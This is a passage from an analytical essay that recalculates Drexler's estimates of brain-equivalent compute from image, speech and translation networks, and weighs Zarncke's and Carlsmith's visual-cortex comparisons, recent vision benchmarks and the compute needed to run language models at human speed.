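| 10^-4 | 10^14 | 10 |
| 10^-5 | 10^15 | 1 |

The lowest plausible f therefore gives the upper bound on the brain's equivalent compute. Drexler thought a fraction above 0.1 or below 0.001 would be difficult to defend for the early stages of vision that most resemble these networks. For images he used 0.001, the bottom of that range, so 10^13 FLOP/s is the highest estimate the range allows.

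Drexler may also have made his fractions too low by relying on the size of brain regions. Brain scans show that tissue engaged in a task is more active than the rest, so its share of the brain's activity should be larger than its share of the volume. Drexler compares this to a mixture-of-experts network, which contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and activates only a few for each input. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes language models with up to 4,096 experts, of which four were active at a time. The active experts accounted for 37% to 46% of the arithmetic, so their share of the network's size would badly understate their share of the computation.

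Using an existing program's compute also tends to raise the estimate, since such a program is rarely the most efficient one possible. But the estimate is an upper bound only if f isn't overestimated. If the true fraction for images were 10^-6, the brain would be equivalent to 10^16 FLOP/s, however carefully the network's operations were counted.

### Do the machine costs hold up?

Drexler says he rounded his numbers "vigorously", so he would accept a compute estimate that was off by a factor of two or three. The original papers contain enough detail to recalculate these estimates.

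Drexler's source for the image figure is *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which describes GoogLeNet, a network designed to use 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. A multiply-add is two FLOP, so processing ten images a second takes 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. This is three times Drexler's figure and lowers R from 100 to about 33.

The compute estimate also depends on how accurate the classifier has to be. When a single GoogLeNet processed each image once, its top five predictions missed the correct label for 10.07% of images. The version that won the 2014 ImageNet contest reduced the error to 6.67% by averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each image, which took 1,008 times as much computation. At ten images a second, this comes to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and with f still at 10^-3, the brain would be equivalent to 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A 1 PFLOP/s machine would then have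 about 1/30 of the brain's compute (R ≈ 1/30).

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) soon improved on that result. It reported an error of 5.6% with a single network that processed each image once, using 5 billion multiply-adds. The network was more accurate than the previous year's winning entry and needed about 300 times less computation. At ten images a second it takes 10^11 FLOP/s, the same as the ResNet-152 figure from 2020, which gives an R of 10. This is probably a fairer figure for the image case than Drexler's 100. The result also shows how much of the compute used for a machine task can come from an inefficient way of getting the last few percent of accuracy.

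The speech figure needs a larger correction. Drexler took Deep Speech 2 to use about 10^9 FLOP/s, but the training details in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) imply more. The training computers sustained about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for three to five days, a total of 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The network went through 11,940 hours of speech 20 times, or 8.6 × 10^8 seconds. Training therefore took 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP per second of speech. Running a network takes about a third as much compute as training it on the same material, because training also works backwards through each example to adjust the network. Running Deep Speech 2 would therefore take 5 to 8 × 10^9 FLOP per second of speech.

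Two other calculations give similar results. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute used in well-known training runs, counted 98 million multiply-adds per step in Deep Speech 2 and 50 steps per second of speech, which makes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The other calculation uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that one pass through a network takes about two FLOP per parameter. The rule fails for image networks, which reuse the same parameters across the image, but it suits a mostly recurrent network like Deep Speech 2. With 100 million parameters and 25 to 50 steps per second, it gives 5 × 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s. The figure of 25 steps comes from the version Baidu deployed for Mandarin, which advances 40 milliseconds of audio per step.

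Drexler's compute estimate for speech recognition was therefore too low by a factor of five to ten. Correcting it reduces R from 1,000 to between 100 and 200, close to his figures for the other two tasks. These counts leave out a large table of word or character sequences that the system uses to choose a transcription. In Mandarin, a straightforward search needed over a million lookups for every 40 milliseconds of speech, until Baidu's engineers found a way to skip most of them. The lookups require little arithmetic but many memory reads, which a FLOP/s figure doesn't measure.

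The evidence supports the translation figure. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* gives 214 million multiply-adds per step for Google's system, and almost the same for the multilingual version. The number of steps depends on sentence length, which can be estimated from the system's speed. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) translated 6,003 test sentences in 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors, or 4.5 sentences a second, in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. *Sharp Models on Dull Hardware* (2017) gives the system's speed on such processors as 100 words a second, so the average sentence had about 22 words. At one step per word and two FLOP per multiply-add, a sentence takes a little under 10^10 FLOP.

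Google's system also kept 8 to 12 candidate translations as it worked through a sentence. Multiplying by that number gives about 10^11 FLOP, which matches Drexler's figure. This estimate is somewhat too high because the network reads the original sentence only once, although splitting some words into pieces adds steps. Wu and colleagues found that two or four candidates, which require less compute, worked almost as well.

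One sentence a second is also a demanding pace. English speech in Baidu's training recordings averages 14.1 characters a second, so a 22-word sentence takes roughly nine seconds to say. A system that only had to keep up with a speaker would need about a ninth of the compute. Drexler's choice of pace therefore gives higher estimates of both the machine's compute and the brain-equivalent compute than a slower pace would.

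| System | Recalculated cost (FLOP/s) | Brain fraction f | Brain-equivalent compute (FLOP/s) | R | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, one look | 3 × 10^10 | 10^-3 | 3 × 10^13 | 33 | 3 × 10^-5 |
| GoogLeNet, winning entry | 3 × 10^13 | 10^-3 | 3 × 10^16 | 0.03 | 3 × 10^-2 |
| The 2015 Inception network | 10^11 | 10^-3 | 10^14 | 10 | 10^-4 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 5 × 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^-3 | 5 × 10^12 to 10^13 | 100 to 200 | 5 × 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
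| Google translation | 10^10 to 10^11 | 10^-2 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |

If the estimate of the compute a machine uses for a task is ten times too low, correcting it raises both the brain-equivalent compute and the break-even fraction tenfold and lowers R tenfold. For speech and translation, R would still be about 10, so the machine would remain ahead. R would fall to 1 only if the brain fraction f were also ten times too high. The image result is more sensitive to error. With the 2015 network's compute, the machine and the brain are equal if f is 10^-4 instead of 10^-3.

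These estimates include only the arithmetic a task requires, while the 1 PFLOP/s rating is the most a machine can do under ideal conditions. Real software often achieves far less. Wu and colleagues took 3,028 seconds to translate the 6,003 sentences on a Tesla K80 graphics chip, or about two sentences a second. OpenAI rates that chip at 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so translating one sentence a second required about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s of rated capacity, some 40 times the arithmetic in Drexler's figure. Based on rated capacity, R for translation is about 2. Much of the capacity went unused, partly because data had to travel between the graphics chip and the main processor at every step. Google's own chip for neural networks ran the same system eight times as fast. Drexler's ratios therefore describe what well-matched hardware and software could achieve.

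### How long does training take?

R compares only the compute needed to run a system, because immediate neural activity excludes long-term learning. Drexler estimated training compute separately, at about 10^19 FLOP for the image and speech systems and 10^21 FLOP for translation. A 1 PFLOP/s machine would take 10^4 seconds (just under three hours) for the smaller amount and 10^6 seconds (about 12 days) for the larger. People need months or years to learn to recognise objects, transcribe speech or translate a language.

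OpenAI's figures can be used to check Drexler's. They are in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is the work a 1 PFLOP/s machine does in a day. A large image classifier of the ResNet family took 0.117 petaflop/s-days, or just under three hours on such a machine, and Deep Speech 2 took 0.25 to 0.30, or six to seven hours. Both fit Drexler's description. But OpenAI estimated 79 petaflop/s-days for Google's translation system, which is 11 weeks and about seven times Drexler's figure.

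Much of the difference comes from the choice of translation system. OpenAI started with a training run that took nine days on 96 graphics chips, or about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. It multiplied this by about 30 for Google's public version, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times. Drexler's 12 days falls between the two. These times assume a machine running at full speed. At a third of the rated speed, which OpenAI usually assumed for graphics chips, the public version would take about eight months to train. This is longer than the weeks Drexler mentioned, but still short compared with the time people take to learn a language.

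Despite this speed, the networks used an enormous amount of training material. Deep Speech 2's 20 passes through its recordings add up to 27 years of uninterrupted listening, more than any child needs. Drexler acknowledged that the networks of the time required huge amounts of data and generalised poorly, and said that his comparison covered only speed. He expected that software with broad human abilities would have to learn from single examples, as people can, and would therefore train more efficiently.

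He also argued that a system that takes a lot of compute to train need not take a lot to use, because any number of copies can share the result. Training Deep Speech 2, for example, took about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP by OpenAI's count, as much as transcribing one speaker continuously for 82 years at 10^10 FLOP/s. Divided among 1,000 copies, that is equivalent to 30 days of transcription each. A person can't copy a learned language to other people, so each of them has to learn it from the beginning.

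Drexler's training figures come from narrow tasks, and he acknowledged that broad tasks might need much larger machines. He pointed out that developers can use more than 1 PFLOP/s for training, and that they may be able to build broad abilities by training narrower ones in parallel and combining them. Dividing the training compute among many copies of a system doesn't reduce the compute needed for the first copy, because the whole training run must finish before there is anything to copy.

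## How reliable is the match between a brain region and a machine?

Recounting a network's operations corrects only one of the two inputs to a task comparison. Drexler had to judge the other, the fraction of the brain that the task would need. For images and speech, he estimated a brain region's share of the whole brain, then guessed how much of that region the machine's task would need. Either step can go wrong, because a region's share depends on whether you measure its volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, and the machine may do only a small part of the region's work. Vision is a good test of both steps because researchers have measured the brain's visual areas repeatedly and the makers of image classifiers usually publish the compute they use.

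### How big is a brain region?

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is important for controlling movement, shows how much an estimate for the whole brain can depend on how a region's share of the brain is measured. Carlsmith gives the cerebellum about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, but only 10% of its mass and less than 10% of its energy use. The cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass, but *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives it only 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total. If a machine could do everything the cerebellum does with 10^14 FLOP/s, scaling up by neurons would give 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while scaling up by mass would give 10^15.

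Most of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which have relatively few synapses each. If computation happens mainly at synapses, a neuron count overstates the cerebellum's share of the brain's compute. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments, though other researchers dispute this. Carlsmith still doubted that these points justified leaving 80% of the brain's compute out of an estimate, since tasks such as neurosurgery or calligraphy may depend on the cerebellum. *Small but Mighty*, a 2024 article on misunderstandings about the cerebellum, links it to thinking, partly because its outer parts expanded along with the cortex during evolution.

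The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Gunnar Zarncke, in *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, gives it a volume of 11 cubic centimetres and 280 million neurons. That is about 1% of the brain's volume but only 0.3% of its neurons, and the cerebellum accounts for most of the difference. V1 has almost 2% of the cortex's neurons.

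| Region | Share of neurons | Share of mass or volume | Share of energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 80% | 10% | under 10% |
| Cerebral cortex | 19% | 82% | not given |
| V1 | 0.3% to 3% | about 1% | about 1% |

The count of 280 million neurons in V1 is probably too low. It matches a 1995 estimate of 140 million V1 neurons in each half of the brain, which Carlsmith suspected was up to ten times too low. In chimpanzees, whose brains are much smaller, one newer study found 675 million neurons in V1 and another implied about 1.4 billion. Carlsmith therefore used a range of 300 million to 3 billion for humans.

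Zarncke's two figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply 25,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, while *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* uses 150,000, a value that has held up fairly well in chimpanzees, macaques, marmosets and mice. At that density, 11 cubic centimetres would hold 1.65 billion neurons, almost 2% of the brain's total. The same paper uses a smaller V1, 1,470 square millimetres in area and 2.5 millimetres deep, which gives about 550 million neurons.

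The number of neurons in the whole brain is also uncertain, but this matters less. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that it could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, which would change an estimate scaled by neurons by at most 30%.

Counting synapses would give another share. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports that neurons in chimpanzee V1 are smaller and more tightly packed than elsewhere in the cortex, and that smaller neurons tend to have fewer inputs. V1 should therefore have a smaller share of the cortex's synapses than of its neurons. Its share of the whole brain's synapses could still be higher than 0.3%, because neurons in the cerebellum have so few synapses.

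Drexler wanted a share of the brain's activity, which none of these measures quite captures. Energy use may come closest, since signalling consumes much of the brain's energy, but tissue also needs energy for upkeep.

### Zarncke's estimate from V1

Zarncke wanted to compare a brain region with an algorithm that did the same job about as well. He chose CoAtNet-7, an image classifier from Google with 2.44 billion parameters. *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) had described it as the most accurate yet on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories. The network correctly labels 90.88% of the images and, according to the paper, uses about 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP for an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

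Zarncke matched this network to V1, assumed ten images a second and scaled up by neurons:

(86 × 10^9 / 280 × 10^6) × 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP × 10 per second = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

The whole brain has about 307 times as many neurons as the matched region, which corresponds to a brain fraction of 0.33%. Four-fifths of the resulting estimate, or 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, is for the cerebellum, because it contains four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Scaling up to the cortex alone would give 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

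Other measures of V1 lower the estimate, and matching the network to the whole visual cortex lowers it further. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* puts V1 at 1.5% of the cortex's grey matter and a wider zone of visual areas at 22.9%, about 15 times as much. If V1 is 11 cubic centimetres, the wider zone is about 170, or 11% of the brain. Drexler used about 20% in one place and more than 10% in another. Carlsmith, who could not find a good count of the neurons in the whole visual cortex, used 1% to 10% of the brain's total.

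| Region matched to CoAtNet-7 | Measure | Share of the brain | Brain-equivalent compute (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 280 million neurons | 0.33% | 8 × 10^15 |
| V1 | 1.4 billion neurons | 1.6% | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| V1 | 11 cubic centimetres | 0.73% | 3.5 × 10^15 |
| V1 | 0.18 of 20 watts | 0.9% | 2.9 × 10^15 |
| Whole visual cortex | Neurons | 1% to 10% | 2.6 × 10^14 to 2.6 × 10^15 |
| Whole visual cortex | Volume | 11% to 20% | 1.3 × 10^14 to 2.3 × 10^14 |

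The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 60, although every row uses the same machine. All the V1 estimates for the brain are above 1 PFLOP/s, but scaling by the volume of the whole visual cortex gives an estimate well below that.

Zarncke conservatively chose V1 to leave out any processing that classifiers clearly don't do. But a classifier also does some of the work of later visual areas. Many V1 neurons respond to simple features such as lines and edges, while recognizing objects depends on later areas, including the inferior temporal cortex. Leaving those areas out makes the brain fraction too small and the estimate too high. Counting all of V1 assumes that the classifier does everything V1 does. This error has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which of the two is larger.

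Zarncke also scaled up the network's training compute, which he estimated at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying this by the same ratio of neurons gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole brain. Over 18 years, or 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, that is about 10^17 FLOP/s, twice the 5 × 10^16 that he reported.

The mistake may instead be in the training total. Dai and colleagues report 20,100 core-days of training on Google's TPUv3 chips. Each core can perform at most about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the training cannot have taken much more than 10^23 FLOP. That total lowers the result to about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or less if the chips ran below full speed. In any case, this figure is the rate at which a machine would have to work to finish its training in 18 years, not an estimate of running compute.

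### What the visual cortex does besides naming objects

After collecting most of his data, Zarncke realised that the match was poor and nearly decided not to publish. He noted that people, unlike CoAtNet-7, combine blurred fragments from successive eye movements into one scene, form something like a three-dimensional model of it, follow motion, and know that an object still exists when something blocks the view. CoAtNet-7 processes each image separately.

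He also contrasted the eye's 120 million rods, the cells used for seeing in dim light, with the classifier's quarter of a million pixels. This difference matters less than it seems because the retina compresses its signals before sending them along the optic nerve's million fibres. A 512 by 512 colour image contains 786,432 numbers, so the classifier's input is nearly as large as what the visual cortex receives from an eye.

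Experiments on animals show that even V1 does more than process images. Carlsmith cites studies in which a mouse's movements predicted activity in its V1, and others in which V1 responded differently to identical views depending on where the mouse thought it was in a virtual maze. In people, V1 can fill in the missing parts of an interrupted motion. Neurons in the visual cortex also change with experience, while a typical classifier's parameters stay fixed after training. Kate Storrs, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, thought that naming the main object in an image was a tiny portion of what the visual system can do.

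Classifiers also resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Their early layers contain units that detect edges, much as V1 neurons do, and they are among the best available predictors of activity in the visual cortex. In one study of monkeys, a model built from a classifier explained 51.6% of the variation in V1 activity that the images could in principle explain.

That percentage applies only to the activity that the images explained, which was a small part of the total. The image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the 307 neurons recorded, and in those it accounted for about 28% on average. Multiplying that half by 28%, and then by the earlier percentage, which was also about half, gives 7%. Carlsmith treated this as a rough minimum for the share of V1's activity that a classifier can account for. If the classifier also did 7% of V1's work, the brain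 fraction would be between 0.02% and 0.2%, because V1 has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. But predicting some of a cell's activity is different from doing that share of its work, and the figure leaves out every visual area beyond V1.

Classifiers also fall short of people at classifying images. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while people can plausibly recognise more than 10,000 kinds of object, as well as particular things such as their own mug. A classifier can mislabel an image after changes that a person would barely notice. On ObjectNet, a test made from new real-world photographs, the accuracy of the classifiers tested fell by 40% to 45%. A later network recovered part of the loss, with the right label among its top five guesses 80% of the time.

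When researchers showed images for only a fifth of a second, networks beat people by more than five percentage points on images like those in the networks' training data. People generally did better than the networks on altered images.

### A different classifier changes the result

At ten images a second, CoAtNet-7 uses 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. This is 2,600 times the 10^10 that Drexler assumed for his classifier, so for any given brain fraction it raises the estimate for the brain 2,600-fold. Dai and colleagues also describe cheaper versions of the network and compare them with a rival, ViT-G/14:

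| Classifier | Images labelled correctly | Cost at ten images a second (FLOP/s) | Break-even brain fraction | Brain-equivalent compute if the fraction is 1% (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet-0 | 81.6% | 4 × 10^10 | 0.004% | 4 × 10^12 |
| CoAtNet-2 | 87.1% | 5 × 10^11 | 0.05% | 5 × 10^13 |
| CoAtNet-3 | 88.5% | 1.1 × 10^12 | 0.11% | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| CoAtNet-6 | 90.5% | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.5% | 1.5 × 10^15 |
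| CoAtNet-7 | 90.9% | 2.6 × 10^13 | 2.6% | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.5% | 5.2 × 10^13 | 5.2% | 5.2 × 10^15 |

If labelling images takes 2.6% of the brain, an estimate based on CoAtNet-7 makes a 1 PFLOP/s machine equal to the brain, so the break-even fraction is 0.026. If labelling takes 1% of the brain, the machine has about nine times the brain's capacity when the estimate is based on CoAtNet-3, but less than half when it is based on CoAtNet-7. The two networks differ by 2.4 percentage points in accuracy and by a factor of 23 in compute. ViT-G/14 and CoAtNet-6 are equally accurate, but one uses more than three times as much compute as the other.

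The compute figures in the table are probably about half of what they should be, because the published counts appear to treat each multiply-add as one operation. For example, the published figure for ViT-L/16, another network that Dai and colleagues list, is 190.7 billion. The network divides an image of 384 by 384 pixels into 576 patches and passes each one through most of its 304 million parameters, which takes about 175 billion multiply-adds, plus some more to compare the patches with one another. *CanViT* (2026), which describes a newer vision model, counts each multiply-add as two FLOP. By that convention, CoAtNet-7 needs about 5.2 × 10^12 FLOP per image, its break-even fraction is 0.052, and Zarncke's estimate for the brain doubles to 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

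To find how much compute is enough for a task, you would normally choose the machine that does it well enough with the least compute. People do not set a very high standard on ImageNet. Carlsmith cites a person who included the right label among five guesses for 94.9% of the images. EfficientNet-B2, a classifier designed to save compute, reaches about 95% with 10^9 FLOP per image. Replacing CoAtNet-7 with this network in Zarncke's calculation lowers the estimate for the brain from 8 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

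Accounting for people's speed could lower the estimate further, because they take much longer than a tenth of a second to choose among 1,000 labels, many of them for dog breeds. A machine that only had to match people at this task could process far fewer images per second.

The argument for using a larger network is that ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of human ability. If extra compute makes a classifier more reliable on unfamiliar photographs, the larger network may be the fairer match. Carlsmith based his own estimate on this idea.

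### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, which takes 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. He then needed to estimate what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes to tasks like image classification, and how much more compute a classifier would need to match people fully at such tasks, including on unfamiliar images.

For the second number, Carlsmith considered factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. The factor of 10 is roughly the extra compute needed to raise the input from about 150,000 values to the million signals in the optic nerve. The factor of 100 is about how much more compute BiT-L, the network that did better on ObjectNet, uses than EfficientNet-B2. The factor of 1,000 allows another tenfold for further improvements, and Carlsmith admitted that this number was arbitrary.

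| Case | Share of visual cortex used | Share of the brain | Extra compute for human-level classification | Brain-equivalent compute (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle case, the adjusted classifier uses 10^12 FLOP/s. Dividing by a brain fraction of 0.1% gives 10^15 FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.01% gives 10^16. The full range spans a factor of about 30,000, with a factor of roughly 300 coming from the brain fraction and another 100 from the allowance for better classification. The range is as wide as possible because the low case combines the largest brain fractions with the smallest allowance, and the high case does the reverse.

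Even with these adjustments, the estimate may be too low if classification is too easy a task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in an image, uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from that network could add a few orders of magnitude to the estimate, though it would also require comparing the network to a larger fraction of the brain, because locating objects covers more of what the visual cortex does.

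Carlsmith distrusted these estimates mainly because the brain fraction might not have a definite value. He compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Both help to move loads, but there may be no sensible way to express one as a share of the other, so even a very low bound, such as a millionth, may be meaningless. The same could be true of a classifier and a visual cortex whose regions exchange signals constantly and take part in many tasks at once.

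He still took the exercise as weak evidence that his range from the mechanistic method, whose upper end was 10^17 FLOP/s, was not far too low. To get an estimate well above that, he had to assume that EfficientNet-B2 does only a thousandth of the computation needed to match 1% of V1, which seemed extreme.

### When loose bounds are enough

Drexler expected objections of this kind and acknowledged that even early visual processing mixes with feedback and attention. He argued that even loose bounds on the fraction of the brain involved, such as his range of 0.001 to 0.1 for early vision, can support a conclusion.

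The reply works if the lowest plausible fraction is higher than the machine's break-even fraction. With a lower bound of 0.001, a 1 PFLOP/s machine has more compute than the brain as long as the classifier uses less than 10^12 FLOP/s, or 10^11 FLOP per image at ten images a second. GoogLeNet and the 2015 Inception network meet this condition, and CoAtNet-3 just misses it.

CoAtNet-7 clearly fails, because its break-even fraction of 0.026 falls inside Drexler's range. A fraction of 0.1 would give the brain 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a fraction of 0.001 would give it 2.6 × 10^16, so bounds this loose don't determine whether the brain or the machine is ahead. The machine is ahead only if labelling images takes more than 2.6% of the brain. That would be about 39 grams of tissue if activity were spread evenly, more than three times the size of V1.

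Some of Carlsmith's brain fractions are far below Drexler's lower limit, partly because Carlsmith measured the visual cortex by neuron count and Drexler by volume. But even with Carlsmith's smallest fraction, 0.003%, EfficientNet-B2's unadjusted compute gives an estimate of only 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. His higher results depend on multiplying the classifier's compute by 100 or 1,000.

These multipliers give estimates in Drexler's terms, in which the brain only has to match the machine's existing performance. If human-level classification takes 1,000 times the compute of EfficientNet-B2, and the brain tissue needed grows in the same proportion, then matching EfficientNet-B2 would take a thousandth of the tissue used for human-level classification. At the top of Carlsmith's high case, this is 3 × 10^-8 of the brain, or about 2,600 neurons. In the middle case, it is about 86,000 to 860,000 neurons.

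It is hard to believe that 2,600 neurons could sort photographs into 1,000 categories ten times a second, so the top of Carlsmith's range looks too high, though the middle case is harder to dismiss. The argument also assumes that a less reliable brain could use fewer resources, which may be false. The neurons that recognise a dog in a clear photograph may be mostly the same ones that recognise it in fog. If so, matching EfficientNet-B2 would take nearly as much tissue as matching a person.

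Thinking in terms of tissue also answers part of the wheelbarrow objection. Even if a classifier does not correspond to any definite share of the visual cortex, we can still ask whether a given number of neurons could do its job. Nobody can yet test this, but it is implausible that a very small number could, and that gives a bound. The bound helps Drexler if his machine uses little compute. If it uses as much as CoAtNet-7, the break-even amount of tissue is so large that we can't clearly judge by intuition whether it could do the job.

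### Human-level vision in 2026

ImageNet is no longer the main test of machine vision. Newer tests evaluate multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images and sometimes video. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of these models on 522 questions that people can answer from a quick look at an image or a short video. One question is whether a car would fit between two parked cars, and another is why someone stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6% correctly.

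Most of the failures came from vision. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers and attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible in the scene, 41% to a wrong inference about something not shown, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. But scores can rise quickly. GPT-6-sol scored 31.2%, while GPT-6.1-sol scored 46.6% and generated less reasoning text.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests simpler perception, such as counting objects or following a line through a tangle. Each of its 2,876 questions was included only if three people could answer it correctly on their own. GPT-6-astra again did best, getting 65.6% right in at least one of three attempts. No model got above 27.5% on counting. The scores are low partly because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. They show that gaps remain, but they understate how well the models see in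 general. GPT-6-astra, for example, scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart.

Zarncke's starting assumption, that machines had matched people at image recognition, was therefore true of ImageNet but not of vision as a whole. An image classifier can still be used for a comparison limited to the task it performs. But no machine in these tests shows how much compute is needed for everything the visual cortex does, so an estimate that matches a machine to the entire region must allow for abilities whose compute needs are still unknown.

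Some of those abilities may turn out to be cheap. Eye movements look like an extra burden in Zarncke's list, but they let the brain examine a small part of the scene in detail instead of all of it at once. *Efficient Semantic Understanding from Digital Foveation* (2026) describes a vision system that works in a similar way. Its running cost is a fixed amount for each image plus an amount for each glance:

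total FLOP = fixed FLOP + number of glances × FLOP per glance

If a few glances are enough, such a system can use less compute than one that processes the whole image at full detail. Choosing where to look next can also take little compute. In *CanViT*, one method of doing this takes less than 0.03% of the compute of a single pass through the network.

The multimodal models, by contrast, use a lot of compute for each answer. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, they generated an average of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per question. Developers have generally not published the sizes of the leading models, but a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter, would need 8 × 10^14 FLOP to generate 4,000 tokens. CoAtNet-7 could label about 300 images with the same compute, and a 1 PFLOP/s machine running at full speed would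 take 0.8 seconds to perform it.

The amount of reasoning also varies widely between models with similar scores. Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 10,407 tokens per question and got 41.6% right, while Gemini-3.7-flash averaged 1,858 and got 39.8%. Claude-Opus-5.5 got 44.6% right with an average of 1,496 tokens. Not all of this compute can be attributed to vision, because the same parameters also let these models write, translate and program.

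## What do language models show about the cost of running general abilities?

Most of the machines in the comparisons above detect, label or transcribe sensory input. A critic could accept those figures and still reject the whole-brain totals, because people also reason, plan and remember. Dividing a classifier's compute by the fraction of the brain that does a comparable task assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per unit of tissue as the visual areas do. Drexler's translation example went somewhat beyond perception, but it covered at most 1% of the brain.

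The brain seems to work differently away from the senses. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles the mass of signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner" brain, which works on the few bits of information that control behaviour. The outer brain does many things at once: the primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules of roughly 100,000 neurons each, and every module analyses its own patch of the scene. The inner brain follows one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister find plausible explanations for the outer brain's huge number of neurons, but not for the inner brain's. Estimates scaled up from vision could therefore be too low if reasoning takes more compute than seeing, or too high if the inner brain uses its neurons inefficiently.

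The same language model can explain a contract, plan a trip and fix a program, so we can compare it with a whole person instead of a patch of cortex. For a machine that could do everything a person does, Drexler's brain fraction would be 1, and we would not have to guess how much of the brain the task uses. No model can do everything yet, so the fraction is smaller than 1 and the brain's equivalent compute is larger than the model's. But a model also holds far more factual knowledge than any individual, and some of its compute may go toward knowledge that a human-level system would not need.

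### How fast is human output?

To run a model at human speed, we need to know how fast people are. Zheng and Meister estimate that people work at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A good typist types 120 words a minute, which is two words a second, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

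Other activities give similar rates. A champion who memorises binary digits takes in about 5 bits per second, a professional StarCraft player puts out about 10, and a blindfold Rubik's cube solver inspects the cube at about 12. Some results are higher, including 39 for speech across 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) notes that the figure of 10 is contested and puts the serial stage of human thought at tens of bits per second. Even if the figure of 10 is off by a factor of four, talking conveys information about as fast as anything else people do, so a machine that communicates only in text loses little speed.

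The rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes per second, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains. It doesn't measure how much work goes into each bit. A chess player who picks one of 32 possible moves supplies 5 bits, whether the choice takes a second or ten minutes. Zheng and Meister also estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person puts out, while the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second. A person's rate of 10 bits per second is useful for setting a machine's pace, but we can't convert it into FLOP/s.

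### The arithmetic behind each word

To produce each token, a language model performs about one multiply-add, or two FLOP, per parameter in use, so:

running compute = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they are a small part of the total. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion per token, including those in 16 of its 896 experts. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one token takes about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP.

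For the speed, Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of what computing can still learn from biology, takes 200 words a minute as the median rate of conversation and two tokens as the average length of a word. That makes 400 tokens a minute, or 6.7 a second:

2 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 6.7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is about 1/700 of 1 PFLOP/s and 1/70 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Smaller models use less compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model that activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, so generating text at the speed of human speech takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

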